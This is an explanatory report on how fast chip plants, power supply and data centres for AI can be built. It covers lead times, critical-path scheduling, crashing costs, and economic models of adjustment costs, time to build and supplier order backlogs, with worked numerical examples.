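# How fast chip plants, power supply and data centres for AI can be built

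## What must be built to add AI computing capacity, and how speed is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) computing capacity is the stock of specialised chips, housed in data centres and supplied with electricity, that companies use to train and run AI models. To add capacity, companies need more chips, which requires more chip plants and more machines to equip them. They also need data centres to hold the chips and power plants or grid connections to run them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data centre investment, and it lists energy bottlenecks among the things that could slow AI progress before 2030.

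Doubling the spending does not halve the time needed to build all this. Some steps have to wait for others, some suppliers have sold their output years ahead, and building faster costs more. The practical question is how much time extra spending can save, at what price, and at what point more money no longer helps.

### From chipmaking tools to running chips

The chain begins with chipmaking tools, the machines that print, etch and inspect circuit patterns on silicon discs called wafers. A few firms make most of them. ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines that do the printing, and Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron supply much of the rest.

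Chip plants, or fabs, are clean rooms full of these tools. An AI chip needs several kinds of plant. Logic plants make the processor that does the arithmetic, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, to designs by Nvidia, AMD, Google and others. Memory plants, owned by companies such as SK Hynix and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. Packaging plants then join processor and memory on a common base, and TSMC does this work too. Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a 2024 essay that forecast the build-out to 2030, identified packaging and memory as the tightest near-term bottlenecks because these plants are more specific to AI than logic plants are, so there was less existing capacity to take over from other customers.

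Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn assemble the finished chips and networking equipment into servers and racks. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Patel and Dean (2025) estimate that one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks costs $3.9 million and draws 132 kilowatts. The largest sites are usually measured in gigawatts (GW), and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. That could power at most about 7,600 such racks, which would cost about $30 billion.

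The racks go into a data centre, a building with cooling, transformers and switchgear. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta build their own and also rent from specialised operators such as CoreWeave and Nebius. Other developers build for AI companies. Crusoe, which started out building Bitcoin-mining centres, is helping to build OpenAI's 1.2 GW Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Electricity comes from the public grid or from on-site generators, often gas turbines from makers such as GE Vernova and Siemens Energy. Using the grid requires a *grid connection*, which means the studies, approvals and construction work needed before a power plant or large user can feed the grid or draw on it.

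Chips account for 60–70% of the cost of a data centre and power generation for about 7%, on Patel and Dean's figures. Chip plants look cheap beside the chips they make. TSMC spent about $150 billion on all its plant and equipment over five years, or $30 billion a year. Nvidia used a fifth of TSMC's capacity, so about $6 billion of plant a year supported roughly $200 billion of Nvidia revenue in 2025. Patel and Dean call this a "fab CapEx overhang" (CapEx is capital expenditure), meaning that the buyers could pay for whole new generations of chip plants. This is good evidence that money is not the scarce input for chip plants, but it doesn't show how soon a plant would open once somebody had paid for it.

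For a while the industry could also grow without building much of the chain. Situational Awareness estimated that AI chips took less than 10% of TSMC's most advanced output in 2024, so AI could expand by taking capacity from phone and laptop chips. Patel and Dean describe two decades in which data centre companies moved into sites with electrical equipment left over from closed steel mills and car factories; Google's first own data centre stood across from a former aluminium plant. Taking over existing capacity is quick, but once the spare capacity is gone, making more chips requires building a new plant, which can't start production until its tools arrive.

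### The build-out in 2026

At the end of October 2026 Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft expected to put $720–740 billion between them into capital spending for the year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, set out how their forecasts had moved:

| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
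| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Total | about $640bn | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

In the third quarter, the four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Alphabet's forecast is about double its 2025 spending, which an analyst put at around $90 billion in an interview Alphabet published in March 2026.

The total is a rough gauge of AI investment. It includes spending that has little to do with AI. In the third quarter, for example, Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion. The total also leaves out other large builders. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of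 *Financial Times* reporting. The companies also do not all count investment in the same way. The forecast in Meta's second-quarter results (2026) includes principal payments on finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases.

Spending is also a poor guide to when capacity will arrive. About 65% of Alphabet's technical spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which can be used soon after delivery if a data hall with power is ready. The other 35% went on data centres, some of which will open much later. Meta has taken a 20% share in data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, but its leases start only in 2029 in Louisiana and 2028 in Texas.

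Microsoft's 2026 forecast was the only one in the table that fell between July and October. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* reported that Microsoft cut the figure by $5 billion because outside companies that rent it computing capacity were running late. The company expected its spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027 as the late capacity came in. The spending slipped even though Microsoft had the money and the customers. Revenue at Azure, its cloud business, had just risen 48% in a year. One quarter at one company is thin evidence about the whole industry, but it is a clear example of late delivery delaying spending.

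### Lead time and its parts

*Lead time* is the time from the decision or order to usable capacity. It is the sum of *queue time*, the wait for a supplier, permit or grid connection before work begins, and *build time*, the time that manufacture, installation and commissioning then take.

A higher bid can move a buyer forward in a queue, but unless the supplier expands, another buyer moves back and the world gets no extra capacity. Build time shrinks only if the builder adds crews or shifts, or finds a better method. Alphabet's long-term commitments partly buy it a reserved place in the queue. At the end of September 2026 they totalled $1.08 trillion and stretched past 2031, according to the quarterly filing cited in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Of this, $924 billion was future purchase commitments and $152 billion was other obligations, including leases that had not yet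 started.

A *serial step* is one that cannot start until an earlier one has finished. For example, technicians cannot commission a rack until the hall has power and cooling. But a company can order chips while builders pour the concrete. In 2024 Situational Awareness put the wait for AI chips at perhaps a year, and the waits for power, land, permits and construction at much longer. A company facing those waits gains nothing from faster chip delivery if it orders in time, because the chips would sit in a warehouse until the building was ready.

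*Adjustment cost* is the extra cost of expanding capacity quickly, above its normal price. Patel and Dean give a hypothetical example. The big turbine makers expect to earn about $100 billion over five years from turbines with a combined capacity of around 100 GW. Suppose data centre companies offered $200 billion for the same turbines in return for faster delivery. The adjustment cost would be the additional $100 billion, which is about twenty years of the makers' current capital spending and could in principle pay for a lot of new factory capacity. Generation is only about 7% of a data centre's cost, so doubling its price adds about 7% to the total, which a buyer may well prefer to leaving chips idle. It is unclear from this calculation whether the makers would build more factories or simply take higher profits.

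### How long one project takes, and how much is finished each year

The speed of construction can mean either duration, which is how long a project such as a data centre takes to build, or *throughput*, which is the amount of capacity that builders complete per year, measured for example in gigawatts.

Suppose a builder starts a 1 GW site every month, and each has a lead time of 24 months, which is about what Patel and Dean give for a site of this size. After the first two years, one site opens every month and 24 are in progress at any time. The builder's throughput is then 12 GW a year, even though each site takes two years.

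Suppose the builder now starts two sites a month instead of one. For the next two years, only one site a month will open, because those sites were started at the old rate. Completions will then double to two a month. In general, completions in any month equal starts one lead time earlier.

Cutting the lead time produces a one-time gain in finished sites, not a lasting rise in the number finished each year. Suppose a builder starts one site a month, and new sites begin to take 12 months instead of 24. A year later, the first fast sites open alongside the last slow ones, and two sites open each month for twelve months. The rate then falls back to one a month, and the builder has gained twelve sites. To finish more sites every year, the builder has to start more.

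Builders need enough people and equipment for all the work in progress, which equals throughput multiplied by lead time. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has spoken of a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. At two years per gigawatt, 104 GW would be in progress at once. The Abilene site has over 5,000 workers for its 1.2 GW, from which Patel and Dean calculate that building 100 GW would take 417,000 people. They call this a naive estimate, and it assumes that all 100 GW are built at the same time. That assumption is about right for a gigawatt a week by present methods. If builders spread the 100 GW evenly over five years, about 40 GW would be in progress at once, which would take about 167,000 people.

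In a fast-growing industry, starts and completions drift far apart. If starts double every year and each site takes two years, the sites opening today began when the industry was starting a quarter as many. Completions are therefore a quarter of present starts. With a three-year lead time they would be an eighth, and with a one-year lead time a half. More generally, if starts double every *D* years and the lead time is *L* years, then

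$$\frac{\text{completions now}}{\text{starts now}} = 2^{-L/D}.$$

So in a growing industry, a shorter lead time is worth more than a single batch of extra sites. Cutting it from two years to one doubles completions at every later date for as long as the growth lasts. The growth rate is unchanged, but the industry is permanently a year ahead of where it would have been.

The gigawatts announced in headlines are at best projects that have started, so counting them as completed overstates present capacity. A count of completed projects alone leaves out capacity that is already on the way.

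### Why surprises are expensive

Long lead times cause shortages when demand turns out higher than buyers expected when they had to order. A company that knew in 2024 exactly how much capacity it would want in 2026 could have ordered it in 2024. It would have had to commit money early, but it would not have run short.

Patel and Dean work through one such case, in which companies plan for AI capital spending to grow 30% a year for five years and then find that they want 40%. On Patel and Dean's projections, 40% growth would bring spending to $2 trillion in 2030, or about 66 GW of new capacity. If the companies never revised their plans, they would fall about 20 GW short. If they corrected their forecasts every year but had to order two years ahead, expecting 30% growth, they would get $(1.3/1.4)^2$, or 86%, of the capacity they wanted, and would be about 9 GW short. A shorter lead time would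 reduce the shortfall, to 7% if they ordered one year ahead.

Companies deeper in the supply chain have to plan furthest ahead, and they have often been the least confident in future demand. A factory for turbines or transformers pays for itself, at usual margins, only if demand lasts 10 to 30 years. Turbine makers expanded for an electricity boom in the early 2000s, and the collapse that followed nearly bankrupted them. By 2024 American utilities had raised their five-year forecast of demand growth from 2.6% to 4.7%, but Situational Awareness argued that this barely reflected what was coming. The essay also called TSMC's forecast of 50% annual growth in AI demand far too low.

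The essay projected about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, though it called its numbers back-of-the-envelope. Four companies now expect to spend well over $700 billion. Even after a generous deduction for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, the projection looks about right or too low. A supplier that dismissed it in 2024 and planned for less would have had sensible reasons, but would now have more orders than it could fill promptly.

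Buyers can take on some of the supplier's risk by paying in advance, signing for many years of output, or offering margins high enough to pay for a new factory within a couple of years, any of which might persuade a sceptical manufacturer to expand. But the factory still takes time to build and start up, so a guarantee signed in late 2026 comes too late to secure the output it could have produced in 2027 if the manufacturer had started it two years earlier.

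## Why extra money shortens a project only up to a point

The time a buyer can save by paying more depends on which steps of a project must wait for others. In the late 1950s, the chemical company Du Pont and the computer maker Remington Rand developed a way to calculate this for building chemical plants. Kelley and Walker described the method in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959) and named it the critical path method.

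### Finding the critical path

A planner first lists every step, how long it takes and which steps have to finish before it can begin. Deliveries count as steps too. The planner then works forward from the start to find the earliest time at which the builders can reach each point in the project. Where several steps lead to the same point, the builders have to wait for the slowest. If $E_j$ is the earliest time for point $j$, and the step from point $i$ to point $j$ takes $y_{ij}$, then

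$$E_j = \max_i\,(E_i + y_{ij}).$$

Working backward from the finish in the same way gives $L_j$, the latest time at which the builders can reach each point without delaying the whole project. The *slack* of a step is the delay it can suffer without delaying the project:

$$\text{slack} = L_j - E_i - y_{ij}.$$

The steps with no slack form at least one unbroken chain from start to finish, called the *critical path*. It is the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, and its length is the shortest time in which the builders can finish.

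*Crashing* means paying extra to shorten steps. Each step has a normal duration, at which it is cheapest, and a crash duration, below which more spending cannot shorten it. Kelley and Walker assumed that a step's cost rises in a straight line as it is shortened from one to the other. To save a month, the planner has to shorten at least one step on every critical path, and chooses the cheapest set of steps that does this. The planner then recalculates, because a path that had slack may now be critical.

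Planners buy the cheapest time savings first. As the project gets shorter, more sequences of tasks become critical, and all of them must be shortened to save more time. Each month saved therefore costs at least as much as the one before. Fulkerson's *A Network Flow Computation for Project Cost Curves* (1961) gives a method for finding the lowest cost at every feasible project length.

### A worked example

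Suppose a hypothetical chip plant takes five steps to build. The shell is the building itself. During hook-up, technicians connect the chipmaking tools to power, gases and water, and during qualification they show that the plant can make good chips.

| Step | Can begin | Normal duration | Minimum duration | Cost per month saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | At the start | 8 months | 8 months | Fixed |
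| Shell | After design and permits | 10 months | 6 months | $40m |
| Tool delivery | At the start | 16 months | 14 months | $100m |
| Hook-up | After shell and tool delivery | 6 months | 4 months | $90m |
| Qualification | After hook-up | 6 months | 6 months | Fixed |

At the normal pace, the tools arrive in month 16 and the builders finish the shell in month 18, so tool delivery has two months of slack. Hook-up ends in month 24 and qualification in month 30. The critical path runs through design, shell, hook-up and qualification.

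The shell is the cheapest step to shorten on the critical path. The owner can save two months there at $40m each, which brings the project down to 28 months. The shell is then ready just as the tools arrive, so there are two critical paths, and shortening the shell alone would not finish the project any sooner. The owner could speed up both the shell and the tools for $140m a month, but it is cheaper to speed up hook-up, which lies on both paths, for $90m a month. Hook-up can be shortened by only two months, after which each further month saved costs $140m.

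| Project length | What the owner speeds up | Cost per month saved | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | Nothing | None | $0 |
| 28 months | Shell, by two months | $40m | $80m |
| 26 months | Hook-up, by two months | $90m | $260m |
| 24 months | Shell and tool delivery, by two months each | $140m | $540m |

At 24 months, every step is as short as it can be, so more spending cannot shorten the project further. By then the owner has paid $540m to cut the schedule by a fifth.

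Whether this is worth paying depends on how much the owner would earn from an extra month of production. An owner who would earn $100m a month should pay to shorten the project by four months, to 26, and stop there. The time saved also depends on where the money goes. An owner who spent $160m to shorten construction of the shell by the full four months, and changed nothing else, would shorten the project by only two months, because the finished building would stand empty for the other two until the tools arrived.

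If a long queue at the tool maker meant the tools took 20 months to arrive, the project would take 32 months and the shell would have two months of slack. Hurrying the builders would then not shorten the project.

The cheapest way to shorten a project can include slowing down a job that was sped up earlier. *Scheduling in Project Networks* (Fulkerson, 1964) works through a small project that can take from 3 to 11 units of time. In the cheapest schedules, one job drops from its normal two units to zero as the project gets shorter, then returns to one unit in the last stage of shortening. This can happen when a job lies between two others that the planner has just shortened together. The path through all three is then shorter than it needs to be, so the middle job can return to a slower, cheaper pace.

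Crashing also uses up slack, so a late task is more likely to delay the whole project. Suppose the shell and the tools in the invented project are each equally likely to be on time or two months late, independently of each other. In the 30-month plan, late tools don't delay hook-up because they have two months of slack, and hook-up starts one month late on average. In the 28-month plan, hook-up has to wait for whichever is later. There is a 75% chance that at least one is late, so the average delay rises to a month and a half. Fulkerson pointed out that, in general, planners who put average durations into the calculation will always get an optimistic estimate of the project's average length.

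### What the method found at Du Pont

Kelley and Walker's first real test was a $10 million chemical plant, which a team of six engineers broke down into 393 jobs. Only about 10% of the jobs were critical. The team also checked 156 design and delivery items and found only seven critical deliveries, three of which Du Pont's ordinary schedulers had missed.

According to the computer, the plant could open two months early at no extra cost, or four months early for a 1% increase in the direct costs that varied with the schedule. Kelley and Walker thought a manager without this information would first have called a four-month saving impossible, then tried to hurry everything at many times the necessary cost. But Du Pont did not use the team's schedules to run the project, so nobody achieved these savings.

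Better evidence comes from Du Pont's works at Louisville, which had to shut down its production units regularly for maintenance. The new method cut the average shutdown from 125 hours to 93, mainly through better planning. Kelley and Walker expected that speeding up the critical jobs would bring it down to 78 hours. About two-thirds of the possible saving therefore came from knowing which jobs were critical, without paying to speed them up.

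### Why hurrying a single step gets more expensive

The invented project has a constant price for each month saved on a step. In practice this price often rises too, for several reasons.

Crowding is one limit. Kelley and Walker give the example of a job with ten workers available but room for only five. At the chemical plant, Du Pont's ordinary schedulers planned to bring in workers faster than the site could hold them, and had to cut back once construction was under way. Kelley and Walker's team allowed for congestion when it estimated what each job would cost at its fastest. A plan can also require more people than the company has. One plan needed 27 mechanics when only eight were available, and rescheduling the work for eight lengthened the critical path by about 20%.

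Longer hours avoid crowding, but they cost more per hour and tire people out. Suppose a crew goes from 40 hours a week to 60, with time and a half for the extra 20. Its pay rises by 75%. If fatigue lowers its average output per hour by 15%, the crew gets only 27.5% more done each week, and each unit of work costs about 37% more. Tired workers may also make more mistakes, in which case some of the extra work goes into fixing them.

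Rework is a particular danger when construction starts before the design is finished. A builder may lay foundations, then learn that the tools are heavier than expected or have to stand somewhere else, and have to break up the concrete and pour it again. The more design and construction overlap, the more the builder has to guess, and correcting a wrong guess can take longer than the overlap saved.

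Adding people also creates work, because newcomers need training and somebody has to coordinate them. The best-known account is *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) by Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM. Brooks pointed out that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without talking to each other, as they can when picking cotton but not when programming. If everybody has to coordinate with everybody else, a team of $n$ people has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to coordinate, so doubling the team roughly quadruples the number of pairs. He summed up his experience in what he called Brooks's law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," though he said this was an outrageous oversimplification.

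Brooks's own example shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. Three people have twelve person-months of work, which should take them four months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one, which leaves nine person-months. If nobody joins, the three will finish at the end of month five. If two people join and one of the original three spends a month training them, only two people make progress that month. Seven person-months then remain, which take the full team of five another 1.4 months. They finish after 4.4 months, which is later than planned but earlier than without the new people. The benefit disappears only if dividing up the work again and doing extra testing adds about three more person-months. Brooks thought it would, but he did not measure it.

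McConnell argued in *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999) that the law holds only near the end of a project, and that Brooks's month of training was far too long for a project only two months old. McConnell added that managers of late projects usually underestimate how much work is left. A project that seems three weeks from completion may need six months, which is long enough for newcomers to become useful. Hsia, Hsu and Kung tested the law by simulation in *Brooks' Law Revisited* (1999). Extra people always raised the cost but, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*, they delayed the project only when enough of its tasks had to be done in sequence.

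Adding people at the start of a project can work better than adding them later. According to an article in Communications of the ACM (2019), extra spending can shorten a software project by at most about 25% of its normal duration, a limit that is consistent across published studies and cost models. There is no reason to expect the same figure for a building.

How much extra workers speed up a data centre probably depends on the step. An electrician wiring one hall rarely needs to talk to a roofer on another, so few of the roughly 12.5 million possible pairs among the 5,000 workers at Abilene need to coordinate. Separate crews can wire identical halls at the same time, which makes this work fairly close to picking cotton. Testing the power and cooling systems together is closer to debugging a program, because a fault in one system can delay tests of the others.

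### Time compression diseconomies

Economists and management scholars have a more general term, *time compression diseconomies*, for the extra cost of doing something in less time. Dierickx and Cool (1989) used it in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* to explain why companies find it hard to copy a rival's know-how or reputation, which they have to build because they cannot buy it. They attribute the difficulty to the law of diminishing returns, with time as the fixed input. A student who takes a one-year business degree may learn less than one who takes two years, even with twice as much teaching per month. Similarly, a company that doubles its research spending for half as long ends up with less know-how. Dierickx and Cool also give the example of a British lord's lawn, which needs only good soil, seed, water and mowing, but needs that care for five centuries.

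A new chipmaker can buy the same machines as TSMC, but its staff still have to learn to run them well.

*The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage* derives these costs mathematically from diminishing returns to effort. A simple version assumes that monthly progress grows with the square root of monthly spending $s$. Finishing an amount of work $W$ in $T$ months then requires $T\sqrt{s} = W$, and the total cost is

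$$sT = \frac{W^2}{T}.$$

Under this formula, halving the time doubles the cost, and saving a fifth of the time raises it by 25%. The formula has no minimum duration, so a buyer with enough money could build as fast as they liked. The hypothetical chip plant costs more to build faster, but it also has a minimum duration. These two features need separate evidence, because showing that speed is expensive does not show that a project is close to its minimum duration.

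Dierickx and Cool noted that haste does not raise the cost of many kinds of asset. Hawk and Pacheco‐de‐Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, found diseconomies in only 12% of the projects they studied. This may be because many projects, like Du Pont's chemical plant, start out slower than they need to be.

### Steps that money cannot shorten

Law and custom fix the length of some steps. A planning authority may have to give the public a set number of weeks to comment, and a larger construction budget will not shorten that period. Companies also set their own limits. Du Pont authorised only a 40-hour week for its chemical plant, so Kelley and Walker's team could consider larger crews but not longer hours. A government or company can change such rules quickly, but it may lose the protection they provided.

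Faster permits do not always shorten a project, however. Suppose a reform cuts design and permits in the invented project from eight months to five. At the normal pace, the shell is ready in month 15, but the tools still arrive in month 16, so the project takes 28 months and finishes two months sooner instead of three. If the owner is already paying for the fastest schedule, the reform saves no time, because the tools still cannot arrive before month 14, and hook-up and qualification take another ten months. But the builders can spend nine months on the shell instead of six, which saves the owner $120m.

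Physical and chemical processes also limit how much time money can save. Concrete hardens through a chemical reaction that extra workers cannot speed up. Engineers commonly specify the strength it must reach after 28 days, although builders can often continue with other work much sooner. The builder can switch from ordinary to quick-setting concrete, but as Kelley told his audience in 1959, there is no curing time in between. Extra money therefore shortens the curing time in one large step rather than gradually.

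Installing the heat-resistant lining of a furnace, known as refractory, has a similar limit. Steelworks and cement plants have to dry and heat a new lining slowly, because water trapped inside can turn to steam and crack it. A larger crew can install the bricks faster but cannot safely shorten the drying and heating.

In a chip plant, the corresponding limit is *wafer cycle time*, the time a wafer takes to pass through all the processing steps, which is roughly three months for advanced chips. More tools reduce the waiting between steps and let the plant process more wafers at once, but each layer of a chip still has to go on top of the one below. If engineers change an early step, they may have to wait most of three months to see the effect on finished chips. Six months of qualification therefore leaves time for about two rounds of changes. Engineers can try many variations in each round,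 but they can't apply what they learn from the first until the second.

These minimum times depend on the method used. Quick-setting concrete takes less time to set than ordinary concrete, and a chip design with fewer layers takes fewer steps to make. A builder who has reached the minimum for one method can finish sooner only by switching to another or changing the order of the work.

### Ways round a sequence

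The simplest way to change the order of the steps is to buy parts before the project has approval. The owner of the invented plant orders its tools at the start. If it waited eight months for the permits, the tools would arrive in month 24 and the project would take 36 months instead of 30. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the authorities refuse permission and the owner loses $500m in deposits. The expected loss is $50m for a saving of six months, whereas saving the last six months by crashing costs $540m. Early ordering works badly if the design is likely to change, because the owner may end up with the wrong tools. It can also mislead suppliers, because if many companies order just to hold a place in the queue, a tool maker cannot tell how many will cancel or how much new capacity to build.

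Builders can also start construction while the designers are still working, if the law allows it. Suppose work on the shell starts in month 5 instead of month 8. The shell is ready in month 15, but the tools don't arrive until month 16, so the project takes 28 months. If a late design change then leads to three months of rework, the project saves no time and the owner also has to pay for the rework. With more rework than that, the project finishes later than it would have in the normal order. Overlapping design and construction therefore suits parts that are unlikely to change, such as roads and drainage. Governments have taken much larger risks of this kind in wartime, when delay would have done more harm than waste.

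With prefabrication, a factory assembles pipes, cables or whole electrical rooms while other crews prepare the site, rather than crews doing this work on site afterwards. Fewer people then have to work in the same space. If a factory could do half the hook-up work in the invented project, the remaining site work might take three months, below the four-month minimum without prefabrication. The buyer has to pay for transport and lifting, and settle the design earlier. Prefabrication fails when the modules do not fit the building or the factory has a long backlog.

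A company that builds regularly can keep a stock of parts with long lead times, such as transformers. At a financing cost of 10% a year, holding $100m of equipment costs $10m a year, plus storage. That is cheap if it prevents even one month's delay to a large site. Stockpiling works best for standard parts that stay useful for years, and poorly for AI chips, which lose value as better ones come out. In a long boom, the first few projects use up the stock, and after that the company can build only as fast as its suppliers deliver.

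Reusing a design saves time on every site after the first. Engineers have less to draw, crews already know the work, and sites can share spare parts. But the owner gives up improvements that would suit a particular site, and a mistake in the original may appear in every copy. Engineers may also have to revise the design when the equipment changes. A data hall designed for today's racks, for example, may not have enough power or cooling for the next generation.

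## Economic models of adjustment costs, delays and the decision to wait

The critical path method helps an owner who has already decided to build. The number of turbines or memory chips available in 2029 also depends on how many factories companies decide to start, and when. Economists have studied these decisions since the early 1960s. They first modelled the extra cost of building quickly, and later added delays and uncertain demand.

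### Convex adjustment costs and q

In the simplest theory of investment, a company can change its stock of machines instantly and at no extra cost, so nothing limits how fast it can expand. In 1963, Eisner and Strotz added a cost of expanding quickly, and Lucas (1967), Gould (1968) and others developed the idea, as Abel and Eberly (1993) recount in *A Unified Model of Investment Under Uncertainty*. The cost is *convex*, meaning that each additional machine a company installs in a year costs more to install than the one before.

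Economists often use a quadratic version. If a company has capital $K$ and adds $I$ a year, it pays an installation cost on top of the purchase price:

$$J = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\frac{I^2}{K}.$$

The number $\beta$ determines how much it costs to expand quickly. Dividing by $K$ makes the adjustment cost of a given expansion lower for a large company than for a small one. *Fixed capital investment and Tobin's q* (Groth, 2017) gives the example of a small firm that has to stop production to install a machine, while a large one can move workers to another line.

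Let each unit of capital cost 1 to buy. Adding one more unit this year then costs $1 + \beta I/K$, because it also makes the other units harder to install. The company should keep adding units until this cost equals the value of one more installed unit. Economists call that value, divided by the purchase price, $q$. So

$$1 + \beta\frac{I}{K} = q, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{I}{K} = \frac{q-1}{\beta}.$$

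If $\beta$ is 2 and an installed unit is worth 1.5 times its price, the company adds 25% to its capital each year, before wear and tear. It adds 50% if the unit is worth twice its price, and 100% if the unit is worth three times its price.

The same formula explains why companies spread an expansion over time. Suppose a company with 100 units wants 40 more. With $\beta$ again at 2, and ignoring the small effect of the company's growth on the cost, installing all 40 in one year costs 16. Installing 20 a year for two years costs 4 each year, or 8 in total. Installing 30 in the first year and 10 in the second costs 10. Halving the time from two years to one therefore doubles the installation cost of the even plan, as in the square-root formula for time compression, but the price of the machines doesn't change.

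Finishing in one year instead of two gives the company the equivalent of 20 more units working for a year. This costs an extra 8, so it is worthwhile only if a unit earns more than 40% of its purchase price in a year.

One difficulty with the theory is that nobody can observe this $q$ directly. It is the value of the *next* unit, or marginal $q$, whereas the stock market values the whole company. *Tobin's Marginal q and Average q* (Hayashi, 1981) shows that the two agree when doubling the company's inputs doubles its output, its adjustment costs scale in the same way, and it is too small to affect its own selling price.

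Makers of turbines, lithography machines and advanced chips are not small in that sense. Suppose a turbine maker sells 20 large turbines a year at a profit of $50m each, or $1,000m in total. A new factory would let it sell 24, but the extra supply would cut its profit to $42m each, or $1,008m in total. The company's shares may be worth many times what its factories cost, yet another factory would add only $8m a year to its profit. *Tobin's q, Economic Rents, and the Optimal Stock of Capital* gives such profits as a possible reason why investment often follows stock market values only loosely and sometimes moves in the opposite direction. A high share price at a dominant supplier is therefore weak evidence that it will soon expand.

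Groth's version also makes two assumptions that matter for the speed of a build-out. The first is that every rate of investment, however high, has a finite cost, so a company can always build faster by spending more. The second is that a machine adds to the company's capital as soon as the company invests in it. Both are reasonable simplifications for a company buying more delivery vans, but neither fits a chip plant that takes years to build.

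### A fixed time to build

Prescott and Kydland (1982), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, made the opposite assumption about delay. In their model of the American economy, new productive capital takes several quarters to build, and the standard version sets the time at four. If companies start projects worth $S_t$ in period $t$, each project takes $L$ periods, and a share $\delta$ of capital wears out each period, then

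$$K_{t+L} = (1-\delta)K_{t+L-1} + S_t.$$

No amount of spending today can raise capital before period $t+L$. But a company can start twice as many projects for twice the money, and they all finish on the same date.

These two models give very different forecasts after a jump in demand. Suppose AI companies value new equipment more, and $q$ at the company with 100 units rises from 1.5 to 2. With convex costs, its investment doubles at once from 25 units a year to 50, and the average cost of a unit, including installation, rises from 1.25 to 1.5. With a fixed delay of two years and no convex cost, it gets no extra units for two years, whatever it pays. After that, it receives all the extra units it ordered, at the normal price.

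In the first two years, a fixed delay is hard to distinguish from a very steep convex cost, because little new capacity appears either way. After that, if delay was the main obstacle, completions should jump about one lead time after orders did, without a large rise in unit cost. If building quickly was too expensive, completions should instead climb slowly and costs should stay high.

Evidence for the fixed delay is mixed. Prescott and Kydland took the length of their lag from published studies of major investment projects, as Todd explains in an article for the Minneapolis Federal Reserve. But *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations: Some New Evidence* (1985) tested a very similar model on American data and got results that conflicted with theirs. The model left much of the variation in investment in structures and in equipment unexplained, though a theory of construction delays ought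 to explain those two series best. This counts against using one delay for a whole economy, but it is weaker evidence about individual plants, which plainly do take years to build.

A fixed delay also rules out crashing, which means paying more to finish sooner. A more realistic model would let builders pay to shorten the lead time, with each further reduction costing more, until it reaches a minimum, as in the hypothetical chip plant.

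### Full order books

Buyers of turbines or transformers also face a queue. A supplier with more orders than it can fill can raise its price, let customers wait longer, or do both. Suppose a turbine maker completes 20 turbines a year and has 60 on order, so a new customer waits three years. If customers order 30 a year, the wait grows by six months every year. If the maker raises its price until they order only 20, the wait stays at three years. The maker completes 20 turbines next year in both cases.

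*Modeling Price Rigidity or Predicting the Quality of the Good that Clears the Market* (Carlton, 1980) treats delivery time as part of what the customer buys. A turbine that arrives in five years is a worse product than one that arrives in two, so a longer wait at the same price is in effect a price rise. In the model, faster production costs the supplier more, customers will pay something for a shorter wait, and the market determines price and waiting time together.

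Carlton assumed, rather than derived, that prices and delivery delays both rise when demand jumps. He relied on earlier findings that the two usually move together, but noted that a market could in principle respond with a higher price and a shorter wait.

In his data for 1958–1972, much of the adjustment came through waiting, with delivery times varying more than prices in all six American industries he examined. In steel, the standard deviation was about 25% for delivery times and 3% for prices. In non-electrical machinery, which includes turbines, it was about 25% for delivery times and 4% for prices. The gap was smaller in electrical machinery, which includes transformers, at 10% and 5%. Longer waits also put customers off in the two machinery industries, where a 10% longer delivery time went with roughly 4–6% fewer orders at a given price.

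These are averages for whole industries, with typical waits of under four months, so they may not apply to equipment with a wait of several years. But they suggest that prices can rise only modestly during a serious shortage. An analyst who looked only at machinery prices in the 1960s would have missed most of the change in the terms buyers faced.

### Why a supplier may wait before expanding

A company may hold off building another gas turbine factory even when prices are high and the queue of orders is long. The factory would not be much use for anything else, so if the company lost its customers, it could not get most of its money back. Economists call such an investment *irreversible*.

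Abel and Eberly put irreversibility and convex costs into one model. If a machine costs 100 new and fetches 40 second-hand, then a company that values it at anything between 40 and 100 neither buys nor sells. Fixed costs, such as the cost of a new clean room however many tools go into it, widen this range. In the earlier example of a company with 100 units and $\beta$ at 2, suppose that expanding at all carries a fixed cost of 4 a year. Investing then pays only if

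$$\frac{K(q-1)^2}{2\beta} > 4,$$

which means that $q$ must exceed 1.4. At that point, the company goes from adding nothing to adding 20% a year. Demand can therefore strengthen for some time without any visible response from suppliers, and then several of them may expand at once.

Uncertainty about demand gives a company another reason to delay investing. Suppose a turbine maker is considering a $1bn factory. If demand lasts, the factory's future profits are worth $2bn today. If demand collapses, the factory is worth $400m, including the resale value of its building and machines. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the company will know which has occurred in a year.

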